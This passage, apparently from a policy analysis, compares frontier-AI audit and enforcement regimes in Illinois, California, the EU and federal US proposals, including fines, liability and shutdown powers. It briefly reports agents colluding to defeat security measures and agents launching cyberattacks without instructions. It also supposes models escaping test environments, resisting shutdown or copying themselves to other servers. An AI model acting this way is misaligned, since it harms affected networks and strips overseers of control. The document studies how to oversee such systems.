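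The company could still be fined. Failing to follow its own framework is itself a violation, and the auditor's report would give the state's attorney general evidence for a lawsuit. Only the attorney general can sue under this law, and the fine can't exceed $1 million for a first violation or $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply to a developer that skips the audit or makes materially false statements about its risks. The audit therefore comes closer to binding developers than the agreements they have negotiated with evaluators, but it depends on the attorney general, who may decide not to sue.

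Federal opposition could also weaken the Illinois law before the first audit. The state passed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. A White House order of December 2025 had already directed federal agencies to block or override "burdensome" state AI rules, according to another Mondaq briefing. The Illinois law would let a developer comply by following designated federal rules instead, but only if those rules included independent audits at least roughly as strict.

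### The audits that California and New York dropped

Legislators in California and New York removed yearly audit requirements from their AI bills before the bills became law. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030. An early draft of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also included a yearly audit.

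California was left mainly with disclosure rules. SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, report certain serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. New York's law also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Officials in both states can punish a company for breaking these rules, but they will usually have to start from the company's own account of what it did.

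### California

In September 2026, California began regulating AI auditors but did not require frontier developers to hire them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), told CBS News that the state could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework". But the companion law, Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), explicitly states that nobody needs an audit to develop or operate an AI system in the state.

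AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. This could include some voluntary work. If METR checked whether a developer was following the framework that SB 53 requires, a lawyer could plausibly argue that METR had to register.

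The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors to describe anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access they received. A developer could not then present a clean report based on a filtered chatbot as though the auditor had tested the underlying model. Auditors must also suggest a remedy for each fault they find, where appropriate.

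Under AB 1405, the auditor gives the report to the company, and neither has to publish it or send it to the state. A company could pay for an audit that finds serious faults, then keep the report private and not act on it. The law's main sanctions are for auditors. After giving an auditor who breaks the rules a chance to correct the violation, the state can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

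The rules on auditor independence became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and join the company days later. The law kept a 12-month restriction on auditing by former employees of the company who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The state agency in charge can add professional standards and could restore the 12-month ban on auditors joining the company.

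SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO has to satisfy the state that it has the expertise to assess AI risks and choose suitable ways to measure them. It may charge the developer a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. The state can suspend or remove an IVO for reasons including conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Every year, IVOs must report to the state and the legislature on their methods and relevant changes in their funding, but not on what they found at any developer.

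According to an analysis by California State Assembly staff, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a safety commission and two kinds of audit, one for compliance with state law and another against an "advanced safety standard". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has neither the commission nor the advanced standard. It requires the Government Operations Agency, an existing department, to write criteria for auditors. This may produce better auditors, but it won't set a threshold that models must meet.

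Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to speed up their implementation. Its opening cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and agents that worked together to defeat security measures. The order brings forward the deadline for publishing the IVO criteria from January 2028 to May 2027, and the deadline for the register from January 2029 to December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in January 2029, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

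The order should increase the supply of approved auditors sooner, but not the demand for them. In November, the expert panel that Newsom convened under the order proposed creating that demand by making independent testing mandatory. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the panel also recommended a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors, to fund a public computing service. The surcharge could discourage thorough audits, because a company would pay more tax on a long, thorough audit than on a cheap one. A flat charge on developers would be better.

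### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever they are based. Among providers of these models, the strictest duties fall on those whose models pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

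The EU AI Act doesn't require an outside audit, but its code of practice comes close to requiring one. Developers that sign the code promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. For each model, they send a report, along with any outside evaluators' reports, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If no outside evaluator took part, they must explain why. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act but can show compliance by other means. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

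The promise of outside evaluation has two exceptions, and both could become large. The first covers a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model the developer can use for comparison. This avoids repeating a full evaluation after a trivial update. But the developer first judges whether a model qualifies, largely from its own tests, and an outside evaluation might prove that judgement wrong.

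The second exception covers developers that look for a qualified evaluator in good time and fail to find one. The code suggests a public call lasting 20 working days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are so scarce that an honest developer could easily fail to find one. But a developer could also use the exception by offering a week of black-box access under a strict confidentiality agreement, then reporting that nobody suitable had applied. The AI Office would therefore need to examine the terms of the offer as well as the number of applicants.

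The Commission can also evaluate a model itself if the provider's documents aren't enough to establish whether the provider is obeying the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the EU's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through the provider's API or other technical means, including access to source code. Unlike METR at Anthropic, an expert appointed this way wouldn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

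Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. They apply to providers that deliberately or negligently break the Act, give misleading information or refuse access for an evaluation. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

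Breaking a promise in the code is not automatically an offence. If a signatory skipped an outside evaluation without a good excuse, the Commission would have to show that the company had also breached a duty under the Act itself, such as the duty to evaluate its model properly. The fine is far larger than in Illinois, but it is less directly tied to a missing audit.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence". Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team test whether that monitoring works, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator test it again, and give the reports to an independent committee of its board. The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems.

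The National Law Review points out that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is not legally binding, contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to check compliance. The accord doesn't specify who counts as independent, what the auditor has to test or what the committee must do about a serious finding. The companies don't have to publish the reports, so the public may have to take their word that they passed.

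The committee is still worth having because its directors would face some legal risk if they ignored a bad report. Under the law of Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly disregard serious warnings, though such lawsuits rarely succeed. But directors' main duty is to the company, and a launch that benefits it could still harm everyone else.

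A company that never hires an auditor currently loses only some credibility under the accord. Supporters could reasonably see the accord as a first draft of a law, since its text suggests that turning the steps into regulation over time may make sense. A short pledge was also quicker to agree on than a statute.

### When a fine is large enough

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it loses. Let G be the gain from breaking the rule, F the fine and p the probability that the company ends up paying it. The fine deters the company only if:

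pF > G

The accord has no penalty (F is zero), so even certain detection would not deter a developer. Whether the laws deter a developer depends on how much it gains by releasing a model too early.

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. That is about $178 million a day. A fine of 3% of $65 billion would be $1.95 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

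These comparisons make the fines look weaker than they are, because releasing one model early adds only part of a company's revenue. Customers keep paying for the models already on sale, running the new model costs money, and some people who would have bought it in March would still buy it in April if it were delayed. Suppose the new model would add 10% to revenue, or $17.8 million a day, and half of that would go to computing and other costs. The company would then gain $8.9 million a day, or about $267 million by releasing 30 days early. The 10%, the 50% and the 30 days are invented for illustration.

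| Fine | Amount | Equivalent revenue | Probability needed to outweigh $267 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | Impossible |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 24 minutes | Impossible |
| EU maximum, turnover of $10 billion | $300 million | 40 hours | 89% |
| EU maximum, turnover of $65 billion | $1.95 billion | 11 days | 14% |

The Illinois fine would not deter this company even if the attorney general were certain to win. The company earns $8.9 million a day, so it would earn back a $1 million fine in under three hours. The attorney general might be able to count several violations separately, but it would take 90 of them to bring the total above $267 million, which the company earns in 30 days.

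The third row matters because the EU bases its fine on turnover in the previous financial year. Frontier developers have been growing so fast that last year's turnover may be a small fraction of this year's. If a company with revenue of $65 billion a year had made only $10 billion the year before, the maximum fine would drop from $1.95 billion to $300 million, and the Commission would have to be almost certain to impose it. The $10 billion is also invented, but the problem arises for any company whose revenue multiplies within a year.

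Regulators also rarely impose the maximum. If the Commission typically fined a company a third of the maximum, the fine in the last row would be $650 million, and the probability needed would rise from 14% to 41%.

A developer that skips its audit saves the money and trouble of having one. If six auditors cost $500,000 each for a year, the audit would cost $3 million, three times the largest fine for a first violation in Illinois. A company that compared only these amounts would pay the fine. In practice, large companies rarely break a clear law so openly, because their lawyers object, journalists notice and customers ask questions. But New York City's experience with its hiring law is a reason not to rely too heavily on these pressures.

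#### How an audit changes the calculation

An audit mainly affects p, the chance that a regulator discovers and proves that a company skipped its safety tests. Without an audit, that chance might be 5%. The expected fine at the EU maximum of $1.95 billion would then be about $98 million, well below the $267 million gain from skipping the tests. If a good auditor raised the chance to 30%, the expected fine would be $585 million, and the company would do better to run the tests.

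This is why a law needs both audits and large fines. Illinois will require audits that may well find violations, but its fine is too small for those findings to matter much to a large developer. The EU's fines are large, but its outside evaluations depend on a voluntary code with two generous exceptions. A law that required developers to hire an auditor, as Illinois does, and set fines as large as the EU's would be stronger than either.

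Raising the fine gives a guilty company more reason to hide what it did. A developer facing a $1 million fine might see little reason not to show the auditor everything, while one facing $1.95 billion might restrict access, argue over every request and look for a lenient auditor. If this reduced p, the chance of being fined, from 30% to 10%, the expected fine would fall to $195 million and the rule would no longer deter violations. Large fines therefore work best when auditors have a guaranteed right of access and developers can't choose their auditor. A much lower fine for companies that promptly report their own violations would also help.

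A fine for each day of violation would deter early release better than a single sum. The company in the example gains $8.9 million for each day the model is on sale. If it has a 50% chance of having to pay, a daily fine above $17.8 million (a tenth of its daily revenue) would remove the expected profit no matter how early it released the model. Legislators could base the fine on current revenue so that a fast-growing company would not be fined on last year's smaller figure.

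The formula leaves out some things that matter to real companies. Managers may care about safety for its own sake, and a developer can lose staff or investors after a public finding. But a developer that launches before a rival may also win customers who stay for years, which would make G much larger than a month's profit. These effects may not cancel out, and they are hard to measure, so a legislature would do better to set a fine that works without them.

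### Lawsuits

Courts can make a developer pay far more than $3 million if its model causes harm. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The case could help settle how far a developer is liable for what an agent does without instructions. If courts hold developers fully liable, every developer will have a stronger reason to find such behaviour before release.

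An audit can strengthen a victim's case in court, even if no law requires the company to act on the auditor's findings. Suppose an auditor warns a company in March that its agents can escape from their test environment. The company changes nothing, and in July the agents break into a hospital's computers. The hospital's lawyers can show the court the March report and argue that the company should pay damages because it knew about the danger and could have prevented the harm.

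SB 813 deals with the credit a developer can get in court for having been audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the developer's audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Mondaq briefing on the California laws says the exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour.

This is a sensible compromise. If an audit gave complete protection, developers would shop for the easiest one and victims would be left uncompensated when harmed by its mistakes, but if it gave none, developers would have less reason to volunteer. The clause refers to an audit having taken place, however, and judges will have to decide how much its quality matters. If a court gave a hurried document review the same credit as six months of testing, developers would have an incentive to choose the review.

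Fear of lawsuits can also make companies avoid audits, because a company with no report has no embarrassing document to hand over. Its lawyers may tell it to keep evaluators away from doubtful systems, or to run investigations through the legal department so that the results are privileged. Making audits compulsory largely solves the problem of companies keeping evaluators away, because they can no longer choose to stay ignorant. Illinois's audit law doesn't let private citizens sue over a missing audit, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact, and the redacted reports will be public.

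Even unlimited damages may deter less than expected. Suppose releasing a model without proper testing adds a 1% chance of an accident that costs $2 billion, and victims have a 50% chance of proving that the company was responsible. The expected damages are $10 million, far below the $267 million gain from releasing a month early. In a catastrophe, the damages could exceed everything the company owns, and beyond that point a worse disaster costs the company nothing extra. Liability is therefore better suited to harms that are fairly common and easy to trace, such as a break-in to a particular company's network, than to the rare disasters that most concern frontier auditors.

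### Insurers and customers

An insurer that must pay for accidents has its own reason to want a thorough audit. When the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began insuring American boilers in the 1860s, it sent engineers to inspect them, because each explosion it prevented was a claim it didn't have to pay. An AI insurer could do something similar. If it covered a developer for $1 billion and estimated a 2% annual chance of paying the full amount, its expected cost would be $20 million a year. An audit that halved the risk for a year would save it an expected $10 million, so it would be willing to pay $3 million for one. It could also refuse to cover a model until the developer fixed the faults.

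An insurer would want a strict auditor, unlike a developer looking for a clean report. But boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous, and no insurer has a similar record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price. Many would probably exclude such losses or cap the cover at an amount too small to matter in a disaster. Insurance without inspections could make matters worse, because the developer would take the risk and the insurer would pay. None of the laws in Illinois, California or the EU requires a frontier developer to carry insurance, and the richest developers could do without it.

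Customers can penalize a company faster than a court can, because they can stop buying without proving anything. Governments are among the largest customers. In March 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state departments to recommend new certifications for companies that sell AI to the state. *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (California Governor's Office, 2026) presented this as a way to make sellers show that they had responsible policies and strong privacy and security standards.

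Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order legally modest. It gave the departments 120 days to make recommendations, and the certifications would require sellers to attest to their policies and explain them, so they would still rely on the company's own statements. California could make the order much stronger by buying frontier models only from developers with a recent favourable report from an independent verification organization (IVO), once there are any. That would create demand for the auditors the state is about to approve, without legally requiring anyone to be audited.

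The threat of losing a state contract would be modest for the biggest companies. A contract worth $50 million a year would be less than 0.1% of revenue for a developer taking in $65 billion. Purchasing rules would have more force if many governments, banks and hospitals adopted the same ones, because failing a single audit would then shut a developer out of a large part of the market.

Governments can also use their buying power for reasons that have little to do with an audit. In February 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Mondaq. Five months later, despite any business it lost as a result, the company's revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year. A purchasing rule tied to a published standard and an independent auditor's finding would be fairer than an official's decision about one company, and developers could plan for it. But a developer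 could still accept losing some customers and keep selling to everyone else.

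## Proposed powers to block a release or shut a model down

Fines, lawsuits and lost contracts come after the developer has released the model, and a rich developer can absorb the cost and carry on. A regulator with the power to block releases can act earlier. If it blocks a model, the developer earns nothing from selling that model until the problem is fixed, so nobody has to work out how large a fine would need to be.

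The power to block a release also determines whether customers can use a model while its safety is in dispute. Suppose an auditor thinks that three break-ins in ten attempts make a model too dangerous to sell, the developer disagrees, and they need four months to settle the matter. Customers can use the model during those months if the law only allows punishment, but not if the model needs approval.

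Punishment has a clear advantage because a court can judge what actually happened. A regulator who blocks a model acts on a prediction, and if the model is never released, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. This is a good reason to rely on fines for common, moderate harms that a company can pay for, but a much weaker one when a disaster could cost more than the company owns or when anyone could copy the model's weights on the day of release.

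### Five powers, from weakest to strongest

A regulator who learned of the three break-ins might have any of these powers:

1. Publish a finding. The regulator announces that the model can break into networks, and customers decide for themselves whether to keep using it.
2. Require a fix. The developer must add safeguards by a certain date, but can usually sell the model in the meantime.
3. Refuse approval. The developer may not release the model until the regulator accepts it.
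4. Revoke approval. The developer must take a model off the market after people have started to use it.
5. Order a shutdown. The developer must stop running the model altogether, which can include training and internal deployment.

A law can include one of the stronger powers but lack a weaker one, which matters because most adverse findings fall short of an emergency. A regulator who could order a shutdown only when a catastrophe threatens might have to let the break-in model go on sale. The power to refuse approval would let the regulator block the model just for missing the standard.

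The European Commission can already order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. American officials have no comparable general power. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*.

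Four American proposals from 2026 would go further: OpenAI's framework "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the FRONTIER Act in Congress, and the California government's report "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond".

| Proposal | Strongest power over a model | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | A compulsory test that cannot block release | The developer | An evaluation by CAISI | The developer may release the model once a deadline passes | No blocking decision to appeal |
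| Amodei's essay | Refuse or revoke approval | The government | Tests by a qualified third party | No deadline given | None described |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency shutdown | The Secretary of Commerce | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | Verifiers must refer such a risk within 72 hours | A fast hearing, then the federal courts |
| California's report | Emergency shutdown | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Immediately | The state's order applies unless a court suspends it |

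### A test that cannot block

OpenAI's framework, published on 2 June, would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release whatever it found, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology that takes its title from OpenAI's framework. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to meet its deadlines.

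Suppose CAISI had 30 days for each evaluation, needed all 30, and could handle two models at once. If five developers submitted models in the same week, three could go on sale without a completed test. A developer could also use up the 30 days by answering questions slowly. Pausing the 30-day count whenever CAISI was waiting for access or answers would prevent that, but it wouldn't help with a shortage of staff.

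What happens at the deadline also affects whether developers want CAISI to be strong. If unfinished tests delayed a release, developers would have a reason to lobby for CAISI to be well funded. Under OpenAI's plan, a weak CAISI would suit them better. CAISI is not ready to take on much more work, since it had no permanent head as of November.

Khan also notes that the framework never defines "severe risk", and that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. OpenAI would have CAISI develop these measurement methods with the companies it measures. The framework proposes that developers stay liable for severe harm, without a blanket exemption. Khan thinks this could give the other duties some force, but OpenAI states it only as a principle.

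OpenAI's approach has some merit as a first step. Officials would see every major model before release, and a test without a veto is hard to misuse for political ends. But OpenAI also argues in the framework that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must decide on the rules and safeguards. It is odd to combine that argument with a plan that leaves the final decision on every release to the company.

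### A power to refuse approval

Eight days later, Anthropic called for a real veto. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fails to meet high safety standards. Every model above a computing-power threshold would undergo outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government would then decide whether the risks were acceptable.

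Amodei says Anthropic held back from such proposals in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. The company instead supported transparency laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois. He now thinks the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview prove that the risks are real.

Amodei's outline omits several details that would determine how effective the power is. It doesn't define an unacceptable risk or set a deadline for the decision. Without a deadline, an official could stop a model indefinitely by never deciding. Amodei also writes in one place that releases "should be blocked or reversed" and in another that the government should have the power to "block or deter" them. A legislature that settled for deterring releases might enact another fine instead of a power to block them.

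A veto over releases would also miss incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test. A regulator would need some power over training and internal deployment as well.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The House sent it to two committees the same day and had taken no further action by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and said the bill could become part of a larger one eligible for a vote in December.

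The bill would cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but larger developers would have more duties. Companies with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only those with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), which the Commerce Department would license. The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough and could see unredacted records at any time.

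Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026), safeguards would be good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. This test could be surprisingly easy to pass. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits next year and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. The people harmed in the disaster might not be the ones who benefit from the model.

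If the IVO decides the safeguards are inadequate, the next step depends on how urgent the danger is. For a problem that is not urgent, the IVO prescribes a fix and checks whether the developer makes it. Under the bill, an IVO normally loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to be too dangerous, but it can keep the licence by proving it spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

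The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day under this part of the bill. But it does not mention a power to keep a model off the market just because its safeguards are inadequate, and it does not specify whether ignoring a prescribed fix would count as a violation. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, asked for more ways to make companies close gaps in safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

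The IVO must refer an "imminent catastrophic risk" to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

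Every order must state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington. Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, slightly more than the $8.9 million a day that the hypothetical developer in the earlier example gained from an early release. Wilful defiance would also be a crime, which may worry executives more than the fine.

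The emergency power may cover more than emergencies. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. A lawyer could argue that a model on sale poses a present risk if it has a real chance of causing a disaster, even years from now. On that reading, the Secretary could use emergency orders much like a power to revoke approval. A developer would argue that "imminent" must mean something more, and the courts would have to decide.

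### California's shutdown plan

California's report recommends that the state, rather than each company, set baseline safety standards. Licensed verifiers would turn these standards into tests and assess large developers throughout training, development and release. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the verifiers would give the state their unredacted findings. This would improve on the Illinois law, under which state officials normally receive the redacted copy.

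The announcement *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes compulsory testing but no rule that a developer must wait for the state's approval. The state's strongest power would be for emergencies. The developer would have the first responsibility for containing a dangerous model, and state officials would step in only if it could not or would not do so. A shutdown order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it while the case continued.

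Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. If a model was attacking other companies' computers, for example, cutting off its internet access might be enough. They would also have to lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate what had gone wrong.

Shutting down a frontier model takes preparation, because copies may be running in many data centres. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that developers would have to plan with cloud companies how to stop training, disable agents and cut off access. Independent specialists would regularly test the plan and check whether a model could resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Developers would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 24 hours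 and other serious safety incidents within 48, instead of the current 15 days.

The plan has no legal force unless the legislature acts. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority", according to Jefferson Public Radio. But Congress could block much of the plan. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary does not include shutdown orders in that list, so California might be able to keep the emergency power but lose the verifiers who would tell it when to use it.

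### The Boeing 737 MAX

Amodei's model for AI regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve the design of an airliner before it can carry passengers and can ground it afterwards. The FAA had both powers over the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. American law allows the FAA to delegate parts of a design's review to the manufacturer's own employees, and the FAA had delegated much of the review of the 737 MAX to Boeing staff. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials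 who decided what airline pilots needed to learn about the aircraft. The FAA therefore approved the aircraft while some of its own officials did not understand how MCAS worked.

The FAA was also slow to use its power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the design. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and many other countries had done so.

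Delegation doesn't always fail. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, partly because Boeing had far more engineers who knew the designs in detail, and flying became extremely safe during that time. But delegation is riskier when the manufacturer has underestimated the dangers of a new feature, and new frontier models often have abilities that surprise their developers.

An AI regulator could easily repeat these mistakes. A regulator that could block releases but had only a few specialists would have to rely on the developer to choose the tests, run them and explain the results. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by giving the work to outside verifiers, although the developer would still hire them. California's idea of having officials assign the verifiers would be safer. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier developers to assess, a government team might be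 faster and more independent than a new private industry. Even with outside verifiers, the Commerce Department would need enough experts of its own to judge an emergency referral within days.

The grounding decision is a reason to put more weight on approval before release. Once airlines had bought hundreds of aircraft and sold the seats, grounding the planes disrupted many people who had done nothing wrong. Withdrawing an AI model that hospitals and banks used every day would be just as disruptive, and officials would be tempted to wait for more evidence.

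### Mistakes and political abuse

A regulator with the power to block releases will sometimes block safe models. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are too dangerous to release. If a test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, the regulator will block four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones. About 70% of the models it blocks will be safe, even though the test is fairly good.

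The regulator could allow each blocked developer a second test by a different evaluator. If that test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, only about one safe model would remain blocked, along with three dangerous ones. But the second test would also wrongly clear about one dangerous model. Legislators, not the evaluator, should decide whether that tradeoff is acceptable, which depends on how bad the disaster would be.

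When a result is as unclear as METR's was for GPT-5.6 Sol, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Under Amodei's approach, a law could require the developer to prove that the model is safe enough. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to justify an order, which protects developers better but would leave many models whose safety is in doubt on sale.

People across the industry worry that an official could use a safety law to punish a company that had criticised the government. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Amodei wants the blocking power limited to the four named risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The FRONTIER Act's expiry dates, hearings and court review would make abuse harder, and Congress would receive a copy of every order. But a provisional order, based only on a preliminary determination,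 could still keep a model off the market for 45 days.

Officials could also abuse the power by doing nothing. Suppose an IVO warns the Secretary of Commerce about a model whose developer is friendly with the administration, and the Secretary ignores the warning. The summary of the FRONTIER Act describes how a developer can challenge an order, but not how anyone can challenge the failure to issue one. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive referrals would at least know about the warning. Requiring the Secretary to answer every referral in writing within a few days, with a copy to Congress, would make this favouritism harder to hide.

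### Helping the largest companies

Large developers can afford tests and lawyers that a new rival can't. Khan calls OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to enter the frontier. The opinion article *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuse on X, argues that a shortage of qualified assessors could keep new companies out as effectively as a ban. Established developers could book assessors far in advance, and a smaller company could run out of money while it waited.

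OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It is fair to be suspicious when a company supports a law that would regulate it, but a large company's support doesn't make an audit useless. The bill reserves its most expensive duty for companies with over $5 billion in revenue, and it would require an annual report to Congress on the market for verifiers and their independence.

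Exempting smaller companies also creates a gap, because a developer could spend $20 billion on a dangerous model but have little revenue if it had not started selling anything. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it, but no IVO would be inside the company to warn of the danger. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise its thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. If better methods made it possible to train an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

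A better way to protect small developers would be to require testing based on what a model can do and have a public fund pay for the first evaluation. Representative Josh Gottheimer has proposed compulsory government review, which could also reduce dependence on a few private firms. But a government queue can be just as slow as a private one, so either system would need enough evaluators.

### Open weights and developers abroad

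A shutdown order works only if somebody can switch the model off. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can delete its own copy, but the downloaded copies will keep working. California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

This is a strong argument against relying on emergency powers alone, and it makes approval before release more important for open models than for others. The FRONTIER Act partly accounts for this difference. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, and the developer would have to publish a new risk report by the time of release. But a report published on the same day as the weights would come too late to stop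 anyone from copying them. A regulator would need to see the results before the release and have the power to block it.

Open models have benefits, including for safety researchers, who can examine them without asking a developer for access. Banning all open models would give up those benefits to prevent harm that most of them cannot cause. A refusal to allow a release should therefore depend on test results. Evaluators should test an open model with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them.

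Foreign developers are harder to regulate. As written, the FRONTIER Act covers any company that trains a large enough model and operates in interstate or foreign commerce. American officials could penalise a foreign developer's business in the United States, but they couldn't easily inspect its servers or interview its engineers. If they held back American models, customers might move to a foreign model that nobody had tested.

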